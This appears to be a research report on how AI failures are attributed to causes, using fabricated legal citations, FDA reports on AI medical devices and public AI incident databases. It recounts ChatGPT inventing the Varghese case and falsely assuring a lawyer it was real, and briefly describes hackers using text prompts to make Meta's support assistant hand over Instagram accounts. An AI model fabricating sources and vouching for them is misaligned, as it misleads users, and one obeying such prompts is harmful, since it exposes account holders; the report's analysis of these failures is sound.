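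The taxonomy is based on only 50 incidents, and 14 of these, including all six operational failures, are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company failures. Bajaj leaves the composites out of claims about frequency, but the 36 public incidents are also a poor guide to how common each type of failure is, since they come largely from court documents, regulators, published company accounts and the press.

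"Evaluation blindness" also does not fully describe what Schwartz did. Bajaj writes that Schwartz's review gave him no signal to distinguish real cases from invented ones, but his failure to find *Varghese* when he searched for it was such a signal. By the time he prepared the excerpts in April, at the latest, the problem was that he did not act on a check that had worked.

### How common fabricated citations are now

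The researcher Damien Charlotin collects court decisions about fabricated material in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and was 117 a little over halfway through the fourth. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate tracker for the United Kingdom reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

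The fall is recent. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The latest figures may also still rise, because some cases presumably reach the database late. Robert's numbers imply 944 cases from before 2026, whereas Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December.

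Nobody has counted all the filings that people prepare with AI, so these numbers do not give a rate. If use is growing, the rate has probably fallen faster than the count. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

The database also contains only what a court noticed and wrote about. Scientific papers offer a rough comparison, because researchers can check their references in bulk. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

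### Calculating the share outside the model

Once a rule has assigned each failure to one stage, the calculation is simple:

share outside the model = (input failures + later-stage failures) / all failures

Suppose a group of law firms files 10,000 briefs a year with help from an AI system. The model puts false citations in 1,000 drafts and the lawyers catch 900 of them, so 100 reach a court. Another 20 briefs are wrong because someone gave the model the wrong facts, and 30 because a lawyer misread a correct answer. If we assign each failure to the stage where it began, 50 of the 150 failures, or 33%, began outside the model.

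| | Old model | Better model, same checking | Better model, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with false citations | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Fraction the lawyers catch | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Input failures | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model failures that reach a court | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Later-stage failures | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All failures | 150 | 60 | 100 |
| Share outside the model | 33% | 83% | 50% |

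If the model's errors fall from 100 to 10 while people still cause 50 failures, the share of failures outside the model rises from 33% to 83%, even though 90 fewer faulty briefs reach a court.

Assigning each failure instead to the cause nearest the harm puts every failure outside the model, because a lawyer signed every faulty brief. The share of failures outside the model is then 100% for both the old model's 150 failures and the better model's 60, although the better model is the only reason that failures fell.

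The last column of the table assumes that lawyers trust the better model more and check it less. They still file fewer faulty briefs than before, but lose almost half of the improvement. A larger drop in checking could leave clients worse off than before. If the lawyers had originally caught 99% of the 1,000 faulty drafts, 10 would have reached a court. If they then caught only 80% of the better model's 100 faulty drafts, 20 would reach a court. A coder looking for the first departure would count all 20 as model failures, even though the model had improved and the checking had got worse.

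Lawyers sometimes file the output of good tools unchecked. Legaltech News' *Legal AI Tools Hallucinate Less* (2026) describes a case that shows the risk of doing this, however reliable the tool seems, though one case cannot show that the tool's reliability made anyone careless. Specialised tools also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. Charlotin largely attributes the recent fall in cases to better models and tools. If that is right, any extra trust in the tools has not cancelled out the improvement, at least for the errors that courts notice.

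### Blaming the user or the model

One objection to recording these failures as user error is that it excuses developers for misuse they could have foreseen. The same dispute arises when medical device makers attribute a reported problem to "use error". Mata's case partly supports the objection. ChatGPT gave the invented case *Varghese* a docket number and the names of real judges, and when Schwartz asked whether the case was real, it said that it was and that he could find it on two legal databases. Many other people have since relied on invented cases, often because they could not get a lawyer, so developers can hardly call this use unexpected now.

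But a foreseeable mistake can still be one the user should have avoided. Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese* and had read Avianca's warning, yet the lawyers stood by the cases for another ten weeks. Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that, until the court threatened sanctions in May, he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases. The argument for blaming the product is much stronger for someone without a lawyer who believed its assurances than for Schwartz after the warning.

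The opposite objection is that blaming the model hides procedures that people could fix. Bajaj points out that without verification, a model that invented citations at a rate of only 0.1% would still produce a legal error every 1,000 requests. Avianca's lawyers found the invented cases by trying to look them up, a check that would have worked just as well if a junior lawyer had invented them.

Procedures also have limits, because they put the work of checking on every user, including those least able to do it, and searching for a case will not catch every error. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, warns that AI tools also produce false claims and quotations that are hard to detect. A lawyer may confirm that a case exists without noticing that it lacks the quoted sentence.

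Much of this disagreement comes from recording only one cause. A fuller record of Mata's case would list that the model invented court decisions, that Schwartz did not act on a failed search, that LoDuca checked nothing, and that the court held both lawyers and their firm responsible. The developer could then learn from the first fact and law firms from the others. The drawback is that percentages by cause would add up to more than 100.

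### When the patients change

Some failures are hard to assign to a stage even under a single rule. For example, a tool can lose accuracy when the patients it is used on change. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that its maker trained on mammograms of women over 50. The hospital then starts screening younger women, who tend to have denser breast tissue, and the tool misses more tumours.

The patient population changed, so a coder might assign the extra misses to the input stage. Another coder might assign them to the model, because training it on younger women could solve the problem. Bajaj's taxonomy includes changes in a system's inputs under "model drift".

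How a report assigns failures to stages can greatly change the share it counts as outside the model. If a hospital traces 30 failures to the model, 30 to other stages and 40 to a change in its patients, that share is 30% when the 40 count as model failures and 70% when they count as input failures. Listing the 40 separately would let readers calculate both percentages.

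## Reports to the US regulator about AI medical devices

In the United States, software that reads scans or calculates insulin doses usually counts as a medical device, so some of its failures are recorded in a public database. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices and receives over two million reports a year about devices of every kind, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Several groups of researchers have searched these reports for AI products. The most detailed analysis traced 82% of events to the data that a device took in, and only 9% to errors in its algorithm. This resembles what laboratories found, but most of the 82% were equipment breakdowns, largely in one model of mammography machine.

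### Who has to report, and what a report contains

The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if the fault calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

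Hospitals have to report less than makers do. They must tell both the FDA and the maker about a death if they suspect a device played a part. They report a serious injury only to the maker, or to the FDA if they don't know who the maker is. They don't have to report malfunctions, and doctors' own practices are exempt from these rules. Patients and medical staff can report voluntarily. The FDA therefore depends heavily on makers, who depend on customers to tell them something went wrong.

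A report names the device, gives the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), assigns codes to the problem and describes in free text what happened. The maker can add its own account, sometimes after examining the device. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists all the fields, and none of them records whether the device uses AI or what input an algorithm received. The FDA warns against using the reports to work out how often events happen or what caused them. Many events go unreported, reports contain errors, and the database does not show how often people use each device. One event can appear several times because a hospital, a distributor, the maker and a patient can each report it.

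Some makers file quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of summary reports on devices of all kinds. In 57% of them, the maker identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, the maker wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count.

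In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a database meant to replace MAUDE that May. It should make reports easier to search. However, *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the launch does not change what companies have to report, so it will not fill gaps left by unreported events.

### The 266 events

The most detailed analysis is *More than algorithms*, by David Lyell and three colleagues (2023). They listed 508 devices that earlier publications had described as using AI and searched MAUDE for reports about them from January 2015 to October 2021. They kept only devices whose approval documents or marketing confirmed that they used machine learning, which left 266 events involving 25 devices. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, hospitals and similar facilities filed 11, and people reporting voluntarily filed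 14.

The researchers gave each event a single cause, either the root cause the reporter identified or the most significant factor leading up to the event. Two researchers classified every event independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Manufacturers wrote nine in ten of the reports, so the classification relies mostly on what they chose to say.

Of the 266 events, 218 (82%) were attributed to the way the device acquired data. In 15 of these, the device captured flawed data, such as a scan with part of the image cut off. In the other 203, it captured no data, so the algorithm had nothing to process. Most of these were mechanical failures that could also have happened to a machine without AI: the arm that carries the X-ray source moved unexpectedly, parts broke or overheated, scans stopped halfway, or the machine didn't start. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184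 of the 266 events.

The last column leaves out the 203 events without data to show where AI devices go wrong when they do process a patient's data.

| Problem | Events | Share of all 266 | Share of the remaining 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device captured no data | 203 | 76% | – |
| Device captured faulty data | 15 | 6% | 24% |
| Algorithm error | 25 | 9% | 40% |
| Other software fault | 3 | 1% | 5% |
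| Fault in displaying the output | 1 | <1% | 2% |
| User's settings, positioning or other input | 11 | 4% | 17% |
| Use for a purpose or in a way the maker advises against | 7 | 3% | 11% |
| Missing from the published categories | 1 | <1% | 2% |

The published categories add up to 265 events, one short of the paper's total. The missing event must be a device problem, because the paper reports 248 of those and its categories include only 247.

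Without the breakdowns, algorithm errors become the largest category instead of a small one. They include wrong measurements of bladder volume, insulin doses that were higher than expected, and a contraceptive app that wrongly predicted ovulation. Together with the other software faults and the display fault, they make up the 29 of 63 events (46%) attributable to the served model. Faulty data, user input and unsuitable use account for 33 (52%). A slight majority of the failures still lie outside the model, but with so few events, chance could easily have reversed the result.

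There are also reasons to keep the 203. A laboratory audit counts a lost tube as a pre-analytical error even though no measurement takes place, and a patient whose scan fails has to come back whatever the reason. But an audit would count a breakdown inside the analyser as analytical. The FDA treats the X-ray machine and its software as one device, and on that basis 93% of the 266 events were device problems and 7% arose from how people used the device. If the model is only the software that processes the images, 89% of the events lie outside it. The 82% figure accurately describes these reports, but it is weak evidence that AI systems mostly fail because of bad input.

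### Which problems hurt people

Lyell and colleagues found that problems with use were rare but often harmful. Ten of the 18 use problems harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems:

relative risk = (10 / 18) / (33 / 248) = 4.2

The 95% confidence interval is 2.5 to 7, so chance is unlikely to explain the ratio, but the reporting rules may. A maker has to report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody. But if a nurse enters the wrong setting and corrects it in time, the device has not malfunctioned, and usually nobody has to report the mistake. Harmless mistakes by users therefore seldom reach MAUDE, which raises the share of reported user mistakes that involve harm. The ratio therefore does not show that a user's mistake is four times as likely to hurt someone as a fault in a device.

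The count of harm also gives equal weight to very different injuries. In 23 of the 43 harmful events, the patient had extra exposure to X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan. In six others, moving machinery struck or hurt a patient, or a patient felt an electric shock. An algorithm probably had no part in most of these.

Some of the remaining harm was much worse. Seven patients received too much radiation after someone defined a calibration curve incorrectly in radiotherapy planning software. One patient died after an ultrasound scan failed to show a leaking heart valve. The operator had used their own image settings instead of the manufacturer's. Treatment started late, but nobody could tell how much difference the delay made. The only other reported death appears in an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software, and the manufacturer could not confirm it.

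In another radiotherapy case, a user working from home during the pandemic on a laptop with a small screen accidentally clicked a function that moved the treatment target. A later review of the plan missed the mistake, and the patient received their first treatment in the wrong place. The researchers classed this as a user input problem. Under some of the attribution rules described earlier, it would instead be classed as a failure of the review or of the software's design.

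### Heart attacks and "normal sinus rhythm"

Six of the seven cases of unsuitable use involved a heart monitor that people can buy for themselves. It records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and its software looks for certain abnormal rhythms. If the heartbeat is regular and starts in the usual part of the heart, the device reports "normal sinus rhythm".

In a heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off the blood supply to part of the heart muscle, but the heart's rhythm can remain normal. The device could not detect heart attacks, and its labelling included this limitation.

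Five people received a "normal sinus rhythm" reading while having a heart attack. One, who had a complete blockage of a major artery, put off going to hospital because the device "said nothing was wrong", and believed the delay had probably caused more damage. Another called an ambulance anyway, two minutes after taking the reading. Of the other three, one did not delay, one may have, and the report on the third is unclear.

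The readings may well have been correct in all five cases. The users wanted to know whether they were having a heart attack, but the software assessed only their heart rhythm. A more accurate rhythm detector would have given the same result, so the failure was one of interpretation. It resembles the case of the row of dashes on the blood gas analyser, except that these users had no medical training and were deciding alone whether to call for help.

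The labelling was probably little help at that moment, since someone with chest pain is unlikely to look up what the device is for. A statement beside each result that it does not rule out a heart attack would be more likely to help. The sixth report about the monitor was a complaint from a customer with a pacemaker, who learned only after buying the device that people with pacemakers should not use it.

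A clinician made this kind of mistake in the seventh case, giving a patient the insulin that a dosing program recommended but not the carbohydrate that was supposed to go with it. The patient's blood sugar fell too low.

### When makers blame the user

The monitor's maker attributed the five heart attack cases to use error. Lyell and colleagues found similar replies from other makers, who wrote that the device had worked as designed and that the user had caused the event. The researchers object that such replies dismiss the device's contribution. In two reports, a maker of radiotherapy planning software also said that its device had worked as designed, but added that it would consider changes to prevent similar mistakes.

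Few makers discuss user error in the public documents for their devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices. The documents for only 30 devices mentioned user error as a potential risk, and the documents for 29 mentioned errors by the algorithm.

An outsider often cannot tell whether a maker is right to blame the user. In early 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" explained some of them. It later told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that some of the other incidents came from problems with displaying data rather than from the AI. It declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.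 If a confusing display misled the users, Medtronic may have described the same failure first as "user confusion" and later as a display problem.

Makers sometimes have good evidence of a user's mistake. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes reports about a glucose meter that works with a phone app. One user got a false result from an expired cartridge of test strips, and another admitted misusing the device. MAUDE lists both events as malfunctions. This suggests that the 7% share of use problems in the earlier analysis could be too low, at least for products people use at home.

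Babic and colleagues also describe a patient whose heart test, a software analysis by the company HeartFlow, came back negative in January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then concluded that an analyst was at fault and not the software. Lyell and colleagues had classed a similar false negative, from software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries, as an algorithm error. The two failures look the same to a patient, and only someone with access to the company's records could tell them apart. Babic and colleagues would therefore like independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report.

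### How many reports concern the AI

A report about an AI device may describe a problem unrelated to its AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 MAUDE reports about such devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that the AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%). Another 148 reports (35%) contained too little information to tell. The AI could therefore have contributed to as many as 60% of the events, or to fewer than 25%, since the 108 were only possible cases.

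Reuters got a lower figure, 8%, with a cruder test. It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. This is likely to be an underestimate, because a report can describe an algorithm's mistake without using any of those words. One report explicitly alleged that the algorithm in a prenatal ultrasound product mislabelled fetal structures and matched them to the wrong body parts. It mentioned no resulting harm, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

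The most serious allegations in the Reuters investigation concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. In that time, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, the agency received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing, alleging that the AI contributed. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a link.

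The increase is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Reuters does not say how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, so reports per operation could have risen much less than the total number of reports. The reports also cannot establish whether a surgeon made a mistake because the software showed an instrument in the wrong place, because someone had set up the system badly, or for a reason unrelated to TruDi.

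A few products also account for most of the reports. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices, and 594 of them (63%) involved just two products. The first, with 319 reports, identifies microbes by comparing a sample with a library of known profiles. Many of its errors seem to come from limits in that library, which is part of the served model. The second, with 275, is the glucose meter. They state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the top five types of product in their own table account for only 824, or 87%.

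The mammography model that supplied 69% of the events in the earlier analysis cannot be in this sample, because no product type outside the top two has more than 101 reports. Both research teams searched the same database over overlapping periods but started from different lists of devices. As a result, the earlier sample consists mostly of reports of broken X-ray machines, and this one mostly of reports of misidentified microbes and wrong glucose readings. A percentage from either sample mainly describes one or two products.

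Babic and colleagues point out that a product may have many reports because its maker is more careful about reporting, rather than because the product is dangerous. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a similar failure could kill someone.

### Failures that produce no report

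Some AI failures can't be detected from any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The tool greatly overestimates the risk, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. Somebody has to compare many predictions with what happened to the patients to detect the error. Researchers can use such comparisons to find that a tool works worse in a new hospital, as they did with a widely used sepsis prediction model, or for one group of patients than for another.

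Laboratories use quality control to look for hidden errors like this, but MAUDE only collects complaints about individual events, so it probably misses many of the model's own errors. The missing reports of harmless user mistakes bias the data in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Doctors may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them. Babic and colleagues note that neither the doctors nor the maker then has a reason to file a report, since an unhelpful tool has not malfunctioned as the FDA defines the term.

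The reports that do exist often lack the details needed to trace a failure. None of the 943 gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports about medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Sometimes the maker tried to find out more, but the user did not reply or refused to help. Without knowing where a device was used and who was operating it, a researcher can hardly judge whether it was used on the wrong kind of patient, the input was badly prepared or the person reading the output was untrained.

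### What recalls add

Recall records are a second source of evidence. In a recall, which is usually voluntary, a maker removes or corrects a product that breaks the law the FDA enforces. For software, the correction can be an update. The maker has to investigate and state a cause, so recall records should contain better evidence about causes than complaints do.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. The makers attributed 109 recalls (60%) to errors in diagnosis or measurement, 44 to delays or loss of function, and 14 to physical hazards. In the 266 events, by contrast, mechanical failures far outnumbered wrong results. One explanation is that a hospital can repair a broken part on one machine, whereas a software error affects every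 copy of the product.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device being cleared for sale, roughly twice the rate for all devices that reach the market by the same route. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were also more likely to be recalled (odds ratio 2.8). Better testing before sale might have caught some of these faults, although the comparison cannot prove it. The count of 182 recalls overstates the number of separate faults, because the researchers counted a recall once for each device it covered.

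Two other analyses seem to disagree about how much users contribute to recalls. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls by root cause. Software design caused 68 (42%), use error caused only two, and makers were still investigating 37. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude that deviations in use were the most common trigger for recalls.

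The data do not fully support the second conclusion. For each of 903 devices, Ren and colleagues checked which kinds of problem had ever been reported and whether the maker had recalled the device. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had a reported problem with usage, 11 with software and 10 with output. These numbers are almost equal, and one device can appear in all three groups. The counts also do not link any reported problem to the reason for the recall. A glucose meter with complaints about users' mistakes would count among the 12 even if it was recalled for a faulty battery.

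Chen and colleagues used the stated causes of the recalls, which are better evidence on this point. But the label "software design" can cover the trained weights, the code that displays results or the code that matches a scan to a patient. A recall with that label therefore involved a fault in the product, but not necessarily in the model.

Recall records are also bound to undercount mistakes by users, because a maker can only recall its products. If users keep misreading a result, the maker's remedy is to change the display or the instructions. If the heart monitor's maker had recalled its product to add a clearer warning about heart attacks, the records might well have listed the cause as labelling or design.

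## What public AI incident databases record about causes

The FDA can require makers of medical devices to report failures, but for most other AI systems the public depends largely on journalists' reporting. Three public databases collect these reports: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC, a repository whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Researchers have developed two schemes for classifying the causes of these incidents, but neither distinguishes between bad inputs, misread outputs and failed handoffs.

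### How incidents get into the databases

AIID depends on volunteers. Typically, someone reads about an incident in the news and submits the article, and human editors decide whether it fits. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. AIAAIC also reviews submissions from the public, and both databases draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

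AIM is largely automatic. It takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant stories. It processes articles in four-day windows, so it may list the same incident twice when a newspaper covers the resulting lawsuit months later.

The sizes below are from Mengesha and colleagues, except the older AIAAIC figure, which is from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

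| Database | What it collects | Who selects the entries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Volunteers and human editors | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and wider controversies, such as job losses | Public submissions and human editors | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
| AIM | Harm (incidents) and plausible harm (hazards) | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |

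The databases seem to overlap little. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three in September 2026, keeping only events since 2016 in which harm had occurred. Of the resulting 9,001 incidents, 6,129 (68%) appeared only in AIM. Some of these may be duplicates, because the researchers kept two records separate when they were unsure whether both described the same incident. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM draw on many of the same sources, so much of the difference probably comes from how each database selects its entries.

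### One news story as a database entry

In April 2026, hackers began taking over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, which Meta had introduced to automate customer service and account recovery. They used simple text prompts to get the assistant to link other people's accounts to new email addresses. The stolen accounts included those of ordinary users and the retailer Sephora, as well as the old Obama White House account. Some of the accounts were later offered for sale.

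Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to turn this record and its news articles into a set of labels. They defined the label fields themselves, and these overlap only partly with the fields in the original databases.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date the harm began | 17 April 2026 |
| Provider of the system | Meta |
| Deployer of the system | Meta |
| Who suffered the harm | A group of people |
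| Type of harm | Economic and reputational |
| Type of risk | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Where the harm first arose | In people's interaction with the system |

Even the deployer is open to dispute, since AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta.

These labels identify the victims and the company, but they don't show where the failure occurred. Perhaps the model should have refused the request. Perhaps the software around it should have required proof of identity before letting it change an email address. Or perhaps Meta should have had an employee approve such changes. The first two would be faults in the served model, and the third a missing handoff. The same entry fits all three, though each would need a different fix.

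Another field in these databases records whether a person reviewed the system's action before it took effect, could have stopped it, or had no part in it. This would help identify incidents in which someone approved a bad output, though it doesn't record why they approved it.

### Causes that experts infer from outside

AIID also hosts the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which covers technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor designed it because outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). Experts label the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical faults that led to the harm.

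An AI system's purpose is nearly always clear from news reports, but its technology often isn't, and the expert labelling the incident usually has to infer the fault. If an automatic translation causes harm, for example, the expert labels the goal as translation and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The expert then chooses the most likely technology and faults, based on which models such systems tend to use and how those models tend to fail. Each label is marked "known" if the expert is nearly certain, or "potential" if the expert is less certain but still favours it.

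In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor reported, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were only "potential". That figure includes labels for goals, which are easier to label than causes, so the share for causes alone was probably higher.

These educated guesses could be very useful to an engineer who wants to know what might go wrong with a similar system, but they are much less useful for counting causes. Experts rely partly on earlier classifications, so one wrong guess can make the same guess look more plausible next time. The incidents also averaged 3.78 technical causes each, so the percentages would add up to far more than 100.

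The taxonomy only has labels for technical causes, which is a bigger problem for identifying the stage at which failures occur. It has no label for a lawyer who files a document without checking it or a nurse who enters the wrong patient's name. Counting its labels would therefore place nearly every failure inside the AI system, whatever the people around it had done. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives, such as that of AI governance.

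Even a technical label can be too broad to explain an incident. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, for which the database lists the cause as "distributional bias", roughly meaning skewed data. They point out that an investigator with more information might discover that the developer had given biased instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. They also describe two crashes of the same type of self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Someone classifying these crashes with little context could easily assign both the same cause.

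*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that AIID hosts several taxonomies but that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

### Human or AI, intended or not

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify all incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its causal taxonomy covers whether the main cause was a human or an AI, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the problem occurred before or after deployment. Each part also has an "other" category.

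MIT reports that about half of the incidents were intentional and only 2% occurred before deployment. The most common purpose of the systems involved was generating deepfake videos. According to MIT's trend figures, the share of incidents that were intentional and the share with a human cause both rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to "lack of capability or robustness" fell.

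That last decline is in a share, so a surge in deepfake scams could explain it. The number of recorded failures has probably risen. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a broader group of system failures, including false information and security attacks, at companies that file reports with the US financial regulator. They found 92 from 2016 to 2019 and 378 from 2024 to September 2026.

A flaw from training usually hurts people only once they use the system, so a news story about the injury will describe something that happened after deployment. The 2% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 98% of problems began after the developer had finished the model.

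The AI Incident Database's definition of the label "human" covers malicious design, improper use and even a poor choice of training data, which would be a fault in the model, so the label is not clear evidence of a failure outside the model. Most incidents with this label are probably deliberate misuse, such as a criminal making a fake video of a celebrity to sell an investment. The database has not published a table that would confirm this, but an earlier classification of 988 incidents attributed 281 to humans and placed 283 under malicious actors and misuse. The two groups may not contain the same incidents, but fraud has risen alongside human causes, which also suggests misuse.

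The same classification shows that the cause label "AI" is a poor measure of model failure. It labelled 416 incidents as intentional, but only 289 incidents had a cause other than AI, so at least 127 were both intentional and attributed to AI. In many of these, the model presumably did what somebody wanted it to do.

Accidents at quite different stages can also get identical labels. The labels in this table are the ones that the definitions suggest.

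| What happened | Likely labels | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal makes a deepfake to defraud someone | Human, intentional, after deployment | Misuse, with no malfunction |
| A clerk sends a tool the wrong patient's scan | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Input |
| A user thinks a normal heart rhythm rules out a heart attack | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Interpretation |
| Nobody passes a tool's warning to the patient's doctor | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Handoff |
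| A tool misses a tumour on a good scan | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Served model |

Only the middle three are the kind of failure that laboratories found so common, and the taxonomy does not distinguish them. Counting every incident labelled "human, unintentional, after deployment" as a failure outside the model would not help either, because a coder may well blame the AI for the user's misunderstanding.

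The use of a language model to classify incidents is a smaller concern. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts classified ten incidents and then agreed on the right answers. All eight language models matched those answers on the causal taxonomy more closely than the experts had originally matched each other. The sample was tiny, but the study suggests that a language model interprets news stories about as well as an expert does. It can't show whether the stories report the causes correctly, because the experts read only the reports that the models read.

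### Which failures become news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions an incident must meet to enter a public database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and keep a record of it. The record must reach somebody who reports it, the database must collect the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each step can add up to a large bias. Suppose 80% of one kind of incident passes each test, and 50% of another kind:

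0.8⁶ = 26%

0.5⁶ = 1.6%

If both kinds were equally common, the first would appear in the database about 17 times as often as the second.

A shocking output from a US chatbot has a good chance of being included in an incident database, because the user can post it online and the company may respond in public. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. Each applicant sees only a refusal, no journalist compares the refusals, and the lender may eventually replace the model without anyone discovering the pattern.

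Failures outside the model probably often do not pass the second test. If hospital staff gave an AI tool the wrong patient's scan, a newspaper might well report a case of mistaken identity without mentioning the tool. If a doctor misread a correct output, it would look like an ordinary medical error. Like the FDA's reports, the databases also miss many of the model's own errors, and nobody knows whether they miss these more often than failures outside the model.

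The mix of causes can also depend heavily on which incidents a researcher can use. In the merged data of Allmendinger and colleagues, malicious actors and misuse accounted for 43% of all 9,001 incidents, and AI safety problems and failures for 13%. Among the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to the financial filings of a company involved, the shares were 8% and 30%. News stories about scams often don't name the company whose AI the criminals used, so an analysis by company can't include these incidents.

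More specialised databases have selection problems too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records about AI agents from news, court documents, security advisories and other sources. A single website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, and leaving out that website raises the proportion of records with real harm from 24% to 31%. The researchers warn that the registry cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail.

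### Separating use from harm per use

The databases also lack a count of uses. Mengesha and colleagues list three things that a count of incidents combines, which can be written as a simple product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × fraction recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as journeys in a self-driving car. Earlier sections called harm per exposure the "rate". If recorded incidents double, the cause could be twice as much use, twice the danger per use, or twice as much attention from journalists.

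The researchers tried to separate these for conversations where people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

The databases were a poor source for answering this question. A search of AIID found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but some of the 12 were safety tests or general stories about large numbers of users, and a language model estimated that together they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. In AIM, the matches rose from eight to 77, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

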